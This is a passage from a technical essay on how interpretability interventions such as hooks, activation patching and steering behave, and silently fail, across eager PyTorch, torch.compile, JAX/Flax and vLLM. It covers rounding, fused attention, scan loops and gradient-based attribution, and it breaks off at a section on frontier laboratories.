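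C should also include the researcher's time. Spending half an hour adding a site to an inference engine takes as long as 9,000 compiled runs save, at 0.20 seconds each. That is worthwhile for a safety monitor that will read millions of requests, but not for a site that may turn out not to matter. Long generations also favour compiled code, because every generated token requires a separate short forward pass. The day-long sweeps in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* would be worth moving to an engine if it has the necessary sites.

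Existing benchmarks help little with the cases in between, because none of them times the same patching sweep in eager PyTorch, `torch.compile` and JAX, and most change the engine, batch size and intervention together. A test that settled the matter would keep the model, GPU, numerical precision, prompts and batch size fixed, and time eager and compiled versions in each framework, each with and without the patch. It would report the first call separately, since that gives C, and repeat the sweep for a new site and a new prompt length to count the recompilations. It would also need enough repeats to measure small effects. In Khatri's test, the unmodified model's speed varied by 5 per cent between repeats, and several runs with probes were faster than the runs without them.

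## When an intervention silently fails or changes the computation

A speed test should also check that the patch took effect, because a failed intervention often raises no error and returns a plausible number. If a hook on the toy model never runs, the clean input still gives 17, which looks like evidence that the site doesn't matter. The causes of these failures differ across eager PyTorch, `torch.compile`, JAX and inference engines, and rounding can change results in all of them.

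### Leftover hooks, shared tensors and wrong modules

Suppose a researcher patches the corrupted run with the clean value h = 5, forgets to remove the hook, and then measures the two baselines. The clean run still gives 17, because the hook replaces 5 with 5, but the corrupted run gives 15 instead of 3. The patched run also gave 15, so the recovery score is (15 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0 instead of the true 86 per cent, and a site that carries most of the effect looks irrelevant.

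Tensors that two pieces of code share cause a different error:

```
def save(module, args, output):
    cache["h"] = output

def steer(module, args, output):
    output += 4

model.neuron.register_forward_hook(save)
model.neuron.register_forward_hook(steer)
model(clean)        # 29, as intended
cache["h"]          # 9, not 5
```

The saving hook runs first, but it stores a reference to the tensor, not a copy, so when `+=` changes the tensor in place, the cached value changes too. Patching the corrupted run with this cache would give 27 instead of 15. Saving `output.clone()` avoids the problem.

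An in-place edit to a module's input can do more damage. On a fresh copy of the model:

```
def blank(module, args):
    args[0].zero_()

model.neuron.register_forward_pre_hook(blank)
model(clean)        # 3, not 5
clean               # 0, not 2
```

The neuron's input, x and the researcher's variable `clean` are all the same tensor, so a hook that zeroes the input in place also zeroes x and `clean`. Every later run on `clean` then starts from 0. A pre-hook that returns a new zero tensor instead leaves x unchanged and gives 5.

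A hook can also be on the wrong module, or on a module that does more than the researcher thinks. Many models create one activation function and call it in several places:

```
class TwoLayers(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.act = nn.ReLU()

    def forward(self, r):
        r = r + 3 * self.act(2 * r + 1)
        return r + 3 * self.act(2 * r + 1)
```

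The clean input gives 122. Ablating only the first layer's h should give 17, but a hook on `act` runs at both calls and gives 2. Off-by-one errors are also common. Hugging Face's models can return the residual stream as a list that starts with the embedding, so entry 5 is the input to layer 5, with entries and layers both counted from 0. Writing that entry back with a hook on layer 5's output erases the layer's contribution. Neighbouring layers usually have similar streams, so the result may look reasonable.

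### Hooks that torch.compile does not notice

In compiled PyTorch, a correct hook on the right module can have no effect:

```
model = Toy()
fast = torch.compile(model)
fast(clean)         # 17

model.neuron.register_forward_hook(ablate)
model(clean)        # 2
fast(clean)         # still 17
```

Two versions of PyTorch's documentation differ on this. According to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023), which is still part of the documentation for version 2.14, the setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` is on by default. With it on, the compiled program has no guards on each module's hooks, so it doesn't detect changes to them. An undated development version of the same page, Constable's *PyTorch 2.0 nn.Module Support*, instead describes guards that detect added and removed hooks and trigger recompilation.

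The released code falls between the two. In PyTorch 2.6.0's *nn_module.py*, if a module has no hooks, the compiler goes straight to the module's `forward` method, which saves compile time, and the setting controls whether it adds a guard to check that the module still has no hooks. If the module has forward hooks, the compiler always adds a guard on their number. It therefore misses a first hook added after compilation, as in the example, but recompiles when a hook that was there from the start is removed. According to the comment beside the setting in *config.py*, the compiler will miss removals as well, which does not match this code. The documentation for version 2.14 gives the same default, so the behaviour has probably not changed.

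Switching a hook on and off can still produce wrong outputs even when PyTorch detects removals. Suppose the researcher compiles the model with the ablation hook attached, removes the hook for a baseline run, and then attaches it again. PyTorch now has two compiled programs. The first requires exactly one hook on the neuron, while the second, compiled without the hook, has no requirement about the neuron's hooks. The next call meets both programs' requirements, so if PyTorch tries the second one first, it skips the ablation and the output is 17 instead of 2.

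Some other hooks do take effect when added after compilation, which makes the gap harder to spot. Jain's list of guards includes the tables of global hooks, so registering a hook for every module at once triggers recompilation. A hook added late to the outermost module should also work, because it runs outside the compiled main function unless the user turns on an option, listed in PyTorch's *torch.compiler.config* (2024), that compiles the two together. A hook that works when a researcher tests it on the whole model may therefore do nothing when moved to layer 5.

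### The 2023 decision behind the default

`torch.compile` at first ignored hooks. PyTorch then made the compiler trace each module's `__call__`, which brought the hooks into the compiled program but required checking every module's hook dictionaries before each run, although most are empty. PyTorch's *Optimize nn.Module __call__ fast path for dynamo (#95931)* proposed replacing these checks with a flag that PyTorch would update whenever somebody added or removed a hook.

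The setting began as an option for people who were sure they wouldn't change their hooks after compiling. PyTorch's *Add dynamo config skip_nnmodule_hook_guards (#97830)* describes it as "not the best we can do" and expresses the hope that faster guards will make it unnecessary. Soon afterwards, PyTorch's *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default (#98371)* turned it on by default, on the grounds that most users have no hooks and shouldn't be slowed down by the checks, and that the simplest case, a hook attached before compilation and never removed, would work without any overhead. The same change acknowledges that this "leaves silent correctness issues" for people who modify or remove hooks later.

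The same change added a warning for users who attached a hook before compiling, which works. PyTorch had no way to warn users who attached one afterwards, the case where researchers need a warning.

This choice was reasonable for the average user in 2023 but poor for interpretability, where most of the work is changing hooks between runs. Speed is also a weaker argument for it now. When PyTorch later began guarding the contents of modules by default, faster guard code kept the worst slowdown in PyTorch's tests to about 1.6 per cent.

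A researcher can set `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards = False` before compiling and accept slightly slower calls, or attach a hook once before compiling and afterwards change only the numbers in the tensors it reads. For hooks that the compiler can't trace, a reply in the forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins* endorses marking them with `torch._dynamo.disable` so that they run in ordinary Python. This causes a graph break, and it doesn't help if the compiler never sees the hook. PyTorch's *torch.compiler.skip_guard_on_all_nn_modules_unsafe* makes matters worse because it removes every guard on modules to save time, so removing a hook would go unnoticed too.

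A compiled piece of the model produces all its gradients together, so the backward hooks for several modules can all run after that piece has finished. A hook that relies on running between two modules' backward passes may then fail.

Logging can also be misleading. PyTorch lets users list logging functions that it may run after the compiled code to avoid a graph break. If the program changes h in place between the logging call and the end of the graph, the log shows the changed value.

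### Side effects and frozen values in JAX

In a compiled JAX function, a line that appends h to a list runs only during tracing and saves a tracer. Using that tracer later raises an error, and running the code inside `with jax.checking_leaks():` can raise the error earlier, when the tracer escapes. A Python counter raises no error, but it increases only when JAX traces the function. It would be 1 after 640 calls with the same shapes, and 3 after a dataset with three prompt lengths.

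PyTorch's compiler used to place some common modules in its graph without tracing inside them. According to PyTorch's *Graph-break on allowed modules if they have hooks (#97184)*, a hook on such a module ran while the compiler traced the graph, but the compiled program kept only the hook's tensor operations. If the hook added 4 to h and counted its own calls, the compiled program would still have added 4 but would not have updated the counter. PyTorch fixed this by adding a graph break around these modules when they had hooks.

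Values that a JAX function reads from outside can also go stale:

```
strength = 4.0

@jax.jit
def steered(x):
    h = relu(2 * x + 1) + strength
    return x + 3 * h

steered(jnp.array([2.0]))         # [29]
strength = 0.0
steered(jnp.array([2.0]))         # still [29]
steered(jnp.array([2.0, 2.0]))    # [17, 17]
```

JAX compiled the 4 into the first program as a constant. The input to the last call has a new shape, so JAX traced the function again and read the new value. In a sweep over prompts of different lengths, each length would keep the strength that was set when JAX first traced that length, and the results would depend on the order of the prompts. The same happens with a global array, such as a steering vector. Passing `strength` as an argument fixes it.

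Flax's `sow` fails more quietly than a Python list. A model can sow h under one type while the researcher captures another:

```
class Probe(nnx.Intermediate):
    pass

# inside the model: self.sow(Probe, "h", h)
y, saved = nnx.capture(toy, nnx.Intermediate)(2.0)
# y is 17, and saved contains no h
```

Looking up h by name would raise an error here, but code that loops over whatever is in `saved`, for example to average a score across layers, would skip h without an error. Code can also miss values when h is present, because Flax by default appends a value each time the model reaches the same `sow`. If the model runs a module on two inputs, h is a tuple of two values, and code that takes the first one ignores the second.

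### How much purity helps

Pure functions on immutable arrays prevent most of the eager failures above. Nothing stays attached to the model after a run, and a cached array can't change later. An intervention can still target the wrong site. The list, the counter and the global `strength` caused trouble because they made the functions impure, which JAX did not prevent. The mismatched `sow` instead results from how Flax determines what to save.

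An escaped tracer takes a few minutes to fix, but a frozen constant is as serious as a leftover hook because both produce wrong but believable numbers. `torch.compile` handles frozen constants better than JAX does. It guards the outside values that a function reads, so it recompiles when `strength` changes.

Purity probably prevents more errors than it introduces, provided that everything that varies between runs is passed as an argument. A reviewer can check that one rule by reading the function, whereas in eager PyTorch the researcher has to think about cleanup, shared tensors and hook order each time. The advantage is smaller for careful users, because a `with` block and `.clone()` prevent most of the eager problems. This judgement is based on how the errors arise, not on how often researchers make them.

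### Prefix caching in inference engines

Many requests to an inference engine begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. The engine stores the attention keys and values it computes for that text. When another request starts with the same tokens, the engine reuses them and skips the computation. vLLM does this by default for most models, in blocks that typically hold 16 tokens.

The first consequence is that saved activations can omit reused tokens. Suppose a researcher sends the same 100-token prompt twice and saves the residual stream both times. The first request yields 100 rows, one per token. The second can reuse six full cached blocks, or 96 tokens, so the model computes only the last four tokens and the researcher gets four rows. A probe on the final token still works, but an average over the prompt would cover only its last four tokens.

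Steering is more dangerous because a vector added after layer 5 changes the keys and values of every later layer, and the engine stores the changed versions. If an unsteered request with the same prompt follows, its tokens attend to steered keys and values, which contaminates the baseline. If the unsteered request runs first, the steered request reuses the unsteered keys and values, and the vector reaches only the tokens that the engine still has to compute. The measured effect therefore depends on which condition ran first. vLLM can also reuse blocks of generated text, so a steered answer can affect the next turn of a conversation after the steering has stopped.

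vLLM looks up each block by its tokens, the blocks before it and a few other details, including the LoRA adapter. It therefore doesn't mix up requests that use different adapters. But it can't know about a vector that a plug-in adds unless the plug-in tells it. The simplest remedy is to start the engine with `enable_prefix_caching=False`, which costs speed when prompts overlap. A request can also carry a `cache_salt`, a string that becomes part of the lookup. Giving each intervention its own salt keeps their keys and values apart, but a repeated request with the same salt still skips tokens, so this doesn't solve the reading problem.

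### Rounding that depends on the intervention

Even an intervention that reads the right value and changes nothing can alter the output. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The next bfloat16 number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻⁷, or about 1.0078, so 1 + 2⁻⁹ rounds to 1. Consider this function for a = 2⁻⁹, which is about 0.00195:

```
def f(a):
    s = a + 1
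    return s - 1
```

In eager execution, the first operation rounds s to 1 when it writes it to memory as bfloat16, so the function returns 0. A fused kernel normally does both steps in float32 and rounds only the result, so it returns 0.00195. If a hook forces a graph break between the two lines, the compiled function also writes s to memory as bfloat16 and returns 0. In JAX, returning s as an extra output may have the same effect, depending on whether XLA continues from the rounded or the unrounded value.

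The fused answer is more accurate here, so a difference from eager code doesn't prove that the compiler is wrong. But because of such differences, the baseline and the intervention should use the same program. Comparing an uninstrumented compiled model with one that has a graph break at layer 5 measures the combined effect of the patch and the change in rounding. It is safer to run the baseline through the instrumented program too, with the patch switched off.

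The recompilation limit can cause a similar mismatch within one sweep. If every site needs a new compilation, PyTorch runs the first few sites in compiled code and the rest in eager mode, which rounds differently. Setting `fail_on_recompile_limit_hit` to true makes PyTorch raise an error instead. PyTorch's `emulate_precision_casts` option makes compiled code round where eager code would, but the compiled code runs somewhat slower.

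Rounding can also cancel an intervention. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.2 to an activation of 100 gives 100. A steering vector with many small entries can therefore have no effect where the residual stream is large, yet still work elsewhere. Doing the addition in float32 helps only if later operations use the result before it is rounded back to bfloat16.

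### A precision bug in Anthropic's TPU code

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how compiler precision affected a production system. Anthropic runs some of its Claude models on TPUs through XLA. In December 2024, its engineers found that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable next token, even at temperature zero, when the model should always choose it.

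The models computed the probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA had moved some of the operations to float32, which the TPU's vector processor handles natively. The XLA setting `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits this by default. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token did not. Suppose one step computes the highest probability as 0.501, and the next keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least that high. In bfloat16, 0.501 rounds to 0.5, so the most probable token is discarded.

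The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This change exposed a separate compiler bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The bug sometimes made the method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes, and its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before or after the method and with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to the exact method and moved some additional operations to float32.

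Both faults were in the code that chooses tokens, not in an interpretability experiment, and the second involved more than rounding. The failure depended on neighbouring operations. This matters for interventions because reading or patching a site adds operations to a compiled program, which could trigger or hide such a bug.

### Tests that catch these errors

Three short checks catch most of these failures. Suppose `run` returns the model's output, with an optional patch, and `read` returns the activation at the site:

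```
base = run(clean)
h = read(clean)

assert close(run(clean, patch=h), base)              # 17 and 17
assert not close(run(clean, patch=h + 100), base)    # 317 and 17
assert close(run(clean), base)                       # 17 again
```

The first check patches a value with itself, which should change nothing. It fails if the cached tensor has changed since the run, if the rows are in the wrong order, or if the code reads one site and writes to another, as in the Hugging Face example. It also exposes the problem with the shared activation function, where the cache ends up with the second layer's value, 35, and writing it to both calls gives 212 instead of 122. In eager code the outputs should normally match bit for bit, but a compiled program may need a small tolerance because saving h can round it.

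A hook that never runs passes the first check, so the second check makes a change that must alter the output. This catches hooks registered too late in `torch.compile` and frozen constants in JAX. The change should be large, because rounding might hide a small one. The third check repeats the baseline to find leftover hooks and damaged inputs. Repeating the second and third checks also catches a compiled hook that works the first time but not the second.

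None of these checks can detect that the researcher is reading and writing the same wrong site. A stronger test for the residual stream is to replace it at every token position in the corrupted run with its clean values, which should produce the clean output. If the researcher had patched an MLP output by mistake, the test would fail because information also bypasses the MLP through the residual connection. The test would still pass if they had patched the stream at a neighbouring layer, so they should also run the chosen layer by itself on its saved input and compare the result with the cached output.

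For an inference engine, the test should also count the saved rows and compare the total with the number of tokens. It should put an ordinary request in the same batch as the steered one and check that the ordinary request's output stays the same to within rounding. To catch contaminated keys and values, it should run the steered request before the baseline, then compare that baseline with one from an engine with prefix caching turned off.

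The last test compares eager and compiled outputs, with and without the patch, and the hard part is deciding how much difference to allow. PyTorch's debugging tools set the tolerance at 0.001 and by default also run a third copy of the model in 64-bit precision. They report a problem only if the compiled model is further from that reference than the eager one is. For the function f above, the reference is 0.00195, the compiled error is 0 and the eager error is 0.00195, so the compiled version passes even though the two outputs differ. For an intervention, comparing the effects (patched output minus unpatched output) is more informative. If the logit difference rises by 2.00 in eager code and by 1.98 in compiled code, rounding is a plausible explanation. If it rises by 2.00 in one and 0 in the other, the patch probably never ran. For cases in between, PyTorch's release notes for version 2.10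 describe a `DebugMode` that records each operation as it runs, which helps find the first operation whose results diverge.

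## Which values can be reached and what can be done to them

Those tests assume that the program holds a value at the site. Attention patterns often break that assumption, even in eager PyTorch.

### Attention patterns inside fused kernels

An attention head gives each token a weight for every token it can attend to, and these weights make up the head's attention pattern. For n tokens, the pattern has n × n entries. At 8,192 tokens and two bytes per entry, one head's pattern takes 128 MiB, and the 32 heads in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B take 4 GiB. FlashAttention, a widely used family of GPU kernels, avoids storing the pattern by working through the tokens in blocks and keeping only running totals.

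Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores 0 and ln 3 and values 8 and 4. The softmax turns the scores into weights of 1/4 and 3/4, so the output is 2 + 3 = 5. A fused kernel gets there differently:

```
after token 1:  total weight 1,          weighted sum 8
after token 2:  total weight 1 + 3 = 4,  weighted sum 8 + 3 × 4 = 20
output:         20 / 4 = 5
```

Because the kernel divides only at the end, the weights 1/4 and 3/4 never exist in memory. (Real kernels also rescale the totals to avoid overflow.) Eager PyTorch calls the kernel as one operation, so a hook can read the 5 but not the weights.

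The simplest workaround is to switch to slower attention code that computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum as separate operations. Any tool can then read or replace the attention pattern. For a 200-token prompt, a layer's patterns take only 2.6 MB, so this is usually the right choice for patching experiments. But doubling the prompt length quadruples the memory, which makes this approach impractical for long prompts. The slower code also rounds differently, so the baseline should use it too.

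To read attention weights on long prompts, a researcher can save the queries and keys and recompute only the weights of interest, as vLLM Hook does. The weights from one token to 8,192 others take 16 KB per head. Editing the recomputed weights doesn't change the model's output, because the kernel has already finished, but the researcher can calculate the head's output from the edited weights and patch that instead. If the weights in the example should be 1 and 0, the head's output should be 8. In most PyTorch models the heads' outputs are the input to a module, so an ordinary pre-hook can write the 8.

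A modified kernel can return extra results. *Custom Ops Under torch.compile* outlines an attention-like operation that returns two intermediate results alongside its output, with a separate function that gives the compiler their shapes. Returning the whole attention pattern would use the 4 GiB of memory again, so a custom kernel is worthwhile mainly when it returns a summary, such as the weight on one chosen token. Such kernels are becoming easier to write. According to *Native-ops DSL support in PyT core*, the latest FlashAttention is written in CuTeDSL, a language that lets developers avoid hand-tuning C++ or CUDA. Writing these kernels still takes specialist skill, and few interpretability teams would want to maintain them.

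Changing the attention pattern is easier than reading it. PyTorch's FlexAttention accepts a small function that edits each score, and compiles it into the fused kernel. Setting the second token's score to minus infinity gives weights of 1 and 0 and an output of 8. The function can also impose a saved pattern by replacing each score with the logarithm of the desired weight, because the softmax then returns exactly those weights. PyTorch 2.11 added a FlashAttention-4 back end to FlexAttention for recent NVIDIA GPUs, so these edits should keep much of the fused kernel's speed.

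Software upgrades can also remove values that used to exist. PyTorch 2.13 added a loss function that combines the final matrix multiplication with the loss and never stores the full logits, which cuts peak training memory by up to a factor of four. Anyone who studies logits during training would have to turn it off.

### One loop body for every layer

A JAX model with 80 identical layers can contain 80 copies of the layer's code, or it can use `jax.lax.scan`, a compiled loop. Two layers of the toy model look like this:

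```
def body(r, weights):
    a, b, c = weights
    h = relu(a * r + b)
    return r + c * h, h

# each array holds one number per layer
stacked = (jnp.array([2., 2.]), jnp.array([1., 1.]), jnp.array([3., 3.]))
y, all_h = jax.lax.scan(body, 2.0, stacked)     # 122 and [5, 35]
```

`body` returns the carry and the current layer's output. `scan` passes the carry, here the residual stream, to the next layer and stacks the output with those of the other layers. JAX traces and compiles `body` once, however many layers there are.

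The same code runs for every layer, so the layer number changes as the program runs and must be a tracer. That rules out `if layer == 5`, but writing to a layer is still easy. `jnp.where(layer == 5, clean, h)` patches layer 5, and the loop can take a stack of steering vectors, one per layer, alongside the weights. For a model with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, that stack takes 1.3 MB.

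Reading is the hard part, because `scan` stacks the output of every layer. Consider the MLP activations of a model the size of Llama-3.1-70B, on a batch of 8 prompts with 8,192 tokens each:

```
one layer:   8 × 8,192 × 28,672 × 2 bytes = 3.5 GiB
80 layers:   80 × 3.5 GiB = 280 GiB
```

A researcher who wants only layer 5 may write `all_h[5]`. If the program contained 80 separate copies of the layer, the compiler would remove the other 79 activations because nothing uses them. With `scan`, the compiled program built the whole 280 GiB stack and then took one slice.

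János Kramár described this problem and a remedy in Conmy, Nanda and colleagues' *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024). The loop carries an array for each activation that the researcher wants, initially filled with zeros, and writes to it only at the right layer:

```
def body(carry, inputs):
    r, saved = carry
    layer, (a, b, c) = inputs
    h = relu(a * r + b)
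    saved = jax.lax.cond(layer == wanted, lambda: h, lambda: saved)
    return (r + c * h, saved), None

(y, saved), _ = jax.lax.scan(body, (2.0, 0.0), (jnp.arange(2), stacked))
```

With `wanted` set to 1, this returns y = 122 and saved = 35. The stored activations now take 3.5 GiB for each layer the researcher asks for. If `wanted` is an argument of the compiled function, changing it doesn't require recompilation.

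In preliminary benchmarks, Kramár found that this made compilation several times faster for medium-sized models such as Pythia 12B and left the program about as efficient. He also submitted the method to Harvest as a new mode for `sow`. His account of the compiler dates from April 2024, so the installed version is worth checking before adding the extra code. Calling `memory_analysis()` on the compiled function shows how much memory it needs, and a figure near 280 GiB would mean XLA still builds the full stack.

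PyTorch users seldom meet this problem, because their compiler normally unrolls the Python loop over layers. They pay for it in longer compile times.

### Interventions that depend on the activations

Suppose a researcher wants to ablate h only when it exceeds 4. In an eager hook this is an `if` statement. In compiled code it can be

```
h = jnp.where(h > 4, 0.0, h)
```

which gives 2 for the clean input and 3 for the corrupted one. The compiled version is less of a sacrifice than it looks. With a batch of prompts, h holds many numbers, and a Python `if` on such a tensor raises an error in eager PyTorch too. The researcher would need `torch.where` there as well. An eager `if` also makes the CPU wait for the GPU's answer before it can launch the next operation.

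`where` computes both alternatives and then chooses between them. This wastes compute if one of them is slow, such as a sparse autoencoder that is needed only when a probe detects deception. `jax.lax.cond` runs only the selected branch, and `jax.lax.switch` does the same for more than two branches. Both require the branches to return arrays of the same shape and type. Under `vmap`, neither saves compute if the condition differs between examples, because JAX then runs every branch for every example.

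PyTorch's equivalents are newer. PyTorch still describes `torch.cond` as a prototype with limited support for input and output types. According to the version 2.5 documentation, branches also could not use outside variables or change their inputs in place. CUDA graphs were another obstacle because the CPU evaluated the condition. Since version 2.12, a CUDA graph can record a `torch.cond` and the GPU can choose the branch, although at release this did not yet work with Inductor, the back end that generates fused kernels (PyTorch, 2026). In September, PyTorch (2026) announced that version 2.14 added `torch.switch` and let CUDA graphs record `torch.while_loop`.

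Shapes are a stricter limit. *Jit-able components*, in the documentation for the JAX library EvoX, gives the example `x[x > 0]`, which JAX can't compile because the length of the result depends on the values in `x`. A researcher who wants to send only suspicious tokens to a second network has the same problem. They can process every token and mask out most of the results, or send a fixed number, such as the 64 tokens with the highest probe scores, and miss any other suspicious tokens.

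### Running Python from a compiled program

Some interventions need ordinary Python, for example to call an outside service or a model in another framework. JAX's *External callbacks* presents three functions that send values from a running program to Python on the CPU. `pure_callback` is the one that suits patching, because it can return a new activation:

```
def ablate_large(h):
    return np.zeros_like(h) if h > 4 else np.asarray(h)

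@jax.jit
def model(x):
    h = relu(2 * x + 1)
    like_h = jax.ShapeDtypeStruct(h.shape, h.dtype)
    h = jax.pure_callback(ablate_large, like_h, h)
    return x + 3 * h

model(2.0), model(0.0)     # 2 and 3
```

`pure_callback` needs the result's shape and type in advance. The compiler may skip the call if nothing uses the result, and according to the JAX documentation, a callback with side effects may behave unexpectedly. `io_callback` is for functions with side effects, such as saving h to disk, and it can also return arrays. The compiler keeps an `io_callback` call even if nothing uses its result.

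JAX can't automatically differentiate `pure_callback` or `io_callback`. Alibaba Cloud's *JAX 中文文档(四)(1)*, a Chinese translation of JAX's documentation, shows `jax.grad` failing when an `io_callback` receives a value that depends on the variable being differentiated. For `pure_callback`, the programmer can supply a derivative by hand, according to JAX's documentation. `debug.callback` works under `grad`, `vmap`, `scan` and `cond`, but JAX's documentation notes that it can't return anything to the model, so it can be used to inspect values but not to patch them.

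A callback that returns a value delays the model because the GPU must wait for the result. If each round trip took 0.1 milliseconds, a callback in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would add 3.2 milliseconds to the roughly 7 milliseconds a token otherwise takes. Callbacks that return nothing can run while the GPU keeps working, which is why the documentation for an older JAX interface described them as generally faster.

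JAX's own callbacks can also slow start-up. According to NovelAI's *jax-callback*, they prevent JAX from reusing saved compiled programs, because each program contains the callback's memory address. The library identifies callbacks by name instead. It can also leave the data on the GPU, though this risks a deadlock if the programmer isn't careful.

PyTorch long relied on graph breaks for the same purpose. Version 2.10, released in January 2026, added a print operator that PyTorch describes as working without graph breaks or reordering. PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile*, from May 2026, extends the operator to tensors spread over several devices and adds tools that log the size of gradients. Neither the operator nor the logging tools change the values they report.

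`leaf_function` goes further. It marks a Python function that the compiler leaves alone and the program calls at run time, and the function can return tensors to the model:

```
@leaf_function
def ablate_large(h):
    print(h)
    if h > 4:
        h = torch.zeros_like(h)
    return (h,)

@ablate_large.register_fake
def ablate_large_fake(h):
    return (torch.empty_like(h),)
```

The second function tells the compiler the shape of the result. Inside the model, the line `h = ablate_large(h)[0]` gives 2 for the clean input and 3 for the corrupted one. Unlike JAX's callbacks, a leaf function needs no hand-written derivative. Gradients flow through it to its arguments as long as PyTorch can differentiate the operations inside, but they don't reach tensors that the function captures from the surrounding code.

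If a leaf function also returns a plain Python number, such as a count of how often it has run, the model receives whatever number the shape function returned during compilation. In an example from PyTorch's source code, the real counter rises to 1, 2 and 3 while the compiled program receives 999 each time. Returning the count as a tensor avoids this. In-place edits are safer in a leaf function than in a hook, because PyTorch raises an error if a leaf function changes an input without declaring it.

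The main drawback of `leaf_function` is that it doesn't yet support Inductor, according to PyTorch's source code from July 2026. PyTorch's examples use the `aot_eager` back end, which captures the graph but doesn't fuse its operations. A researcher can therefore run Python in the middle of a captured graph, but doesn't get the speedup that compiling was meant to provide.

With Inductor, the programmer chooses between a graph break and a custom operator. A proposed addition to PyTorch's tutorial describes the custom operator as the most heavyweight option, since the programmer may also have to write the derivative. For an intervention made only of tensor operations, `nonstrict_trace` skips the compiler's analysis of the Python code but still compiles the operations. It treats tensors from outside the function as constants, according to PyTorch's *torch.compiler.nonstrict_trace*, so a steering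 vector should be passed as an argument.

### Gradients at a site

Researchers call it attribution patching when they estimate a patch's effect from a gradient, as in the earlier toy calculation:

effect ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) × ∂y/∂h

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. For a vector, the researcher adds up the products over its entries.

The estimate can fail badly when the computation after h is nonlinear. Suppose y = relu(h − 3). Patching h from 1 to 5 raises y from 0 to 2. But at h = 1 the relu is off, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0, and the researcher would drop a site that matters. Averaging the gradient between h = 1 and h = 5 helps. The gradient is 0 for the first half of that range and 1 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is correct. This takes several backward passes, but still far fewer runs than patching every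 site.

In eager PyTorch, a hook can ask for the gradient at its site:

```
def keep(module, args, output):
    output.retain_grad()
    cache["h"] = output

model.neuron.register_forward_hook(keep)
model(torch.tensor(0.0, requires_grad=True)).backward()
cache["h"].grad     # 3
```

`torch.compile` makes it harder to collect the gradient of an intermediate tensor. Saroufim (2025) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* that PyTorch runs the backward graph of each compiled piece as a unit. A tensor saved from the middle of a piece therefore has no separate backward step where PyTorch could collect its gradient. The remedy is to add zeros to the tensor and differentiate with respect to those zeros, as Flax's `perturb` does.

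A small change to this trick saves memory. Instead of adding zeros, the model computes

h ← h + m × (h_clean − h)

where m is a single number. With m = 0 the model runs normally, and with m = 1 the formula is a full patch. The derivative with respect to m at m = 0 is (h_clean − h) × ∂y/∂h, which is the attribution estimate itself. In the toy function it is 4 × 3 = 12. A model with one m per layer returns 80 numbers, where separate gradients for the MLP activations in the earlier example would fill another 280 GiB. The same compiled program can then run the full patch for the most promising layers.

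The backward pass also takes memory, because it uses activations from the forward pass. With `jax.checkpoint`, JAX can save only the residual stream that enters each layer and recompute the rest. For the example model, the saved residual stream takes 1 GiB per layer, or 80 GiB in total, so the model would still need several GPUs or a smaller batch.

Gradients for the attention pattern are still available with fused attention, even though the kernel never stores the pattern. A head's output is the sum of each weight times its value, so the derivative with respect to a weight is the value. In the earlier example, that is 8 for the first token and 4 for the second. Multiplying each value by the gradient at the head's output gives the gradient at the corresponding weight.

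### Interventions during text generation

During text generation, a hook that patches position 7 with `act[:, 7] = clean` works on the prompt but fails on the first new token, because the activation then has only one position. The hook therefore has to track the current position in the text. It usually doesn't need to repeat the patch, since later tokens attend to the patched token's stored keys and values.

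In JAX, a compiled sampler needs fixed-size storage for the cached attention keys and values, and it receives the current position as an array. Penzai's tutorial on building Gemma from its parts ends with such a sampler, which still lets the researcher patch activations.

In nearly every design, it is easy to decide after each token how to intervene on the next one. Each token is generated by a separate call to the compiled program, and control returns to Python after each call, so Python code can, for example, stop steering once the answer contains a certain word. The exception is a design that compiles the whole generation loop, because control then doesn't return to Python between tokens.

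Gradients can't pass through the choice of a token, because a small change in an activation either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it to a different token. To attribute a long answer to earlier activations, the researcher first generates the text and then runs all of it through the model in one differentiable pass. An inference engine such as vLLM can generate the text but has no backward pass for computing the gradients.

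### Limits of compilation and gaps in the tools

Compilation itself imposes fairly few of these limits. The program must contain every operation and branch before it runs, and array sizes must be known or at least ones the compiler can plan for. Running Python in the middle of a forward pass always slows the pass if later operations have to wait for the result. A debugger session in which the researcher decides what to try next therefore belongs in eager code.

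Many of the remaining limits exist because the software to remove them hasn't been written. Nothing about compilation prevents `leaf_function` from working with Inductor, and optimised JAX programs can already call Python through callbacks. A compiler could also detect that a researcher wants only one layer out of 80. Attention patterns, however, are missing because of a choice to save memory, which affects both eager and compiled models.

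| Hard case | Eager hooks | nnsight | Tagged JAX functions | Penzai | Inference engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | With slower attention code | With slower attention code | If the model computes them as a separate step | Yes, the softmax is a layer | Read a few heads by recomputing them |
| Saving one layer of many | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a `scan` needs a conditional write | Yes, if the layers are separate | Yes, with a buffer at that layer |
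| Decisions based on activations | Python `if` | Python `if` since version 0.5 | `where`, `cond`, `switch` | `where`, `cond`, `switch` | Conditions built into the GPU program |
| Ordinary Python during the pass | Yes | Yes | Through callbacks | Through callbacks | Only by pausing between pieces of the graph |
| Gradients at a site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text generation | Yes, but slow | Yes, also through vLLM | With a compiled sampler | With a compiled sampler | Yes, at planned sites and full speed |

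## Whether interpretability at frontier laboratories needs a different design

Most of the tools compared so far run open models on a few GPUs. At the companies that train the most capable models, one model can occupy many chips, teams outside interpretability own its code, and the company guards its weights closely. Interpretability researchers there may need a different kind of tool, but outsiders cannot easily judge this because the companies publish only part of what they run.

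### What the laboratories have disclosed

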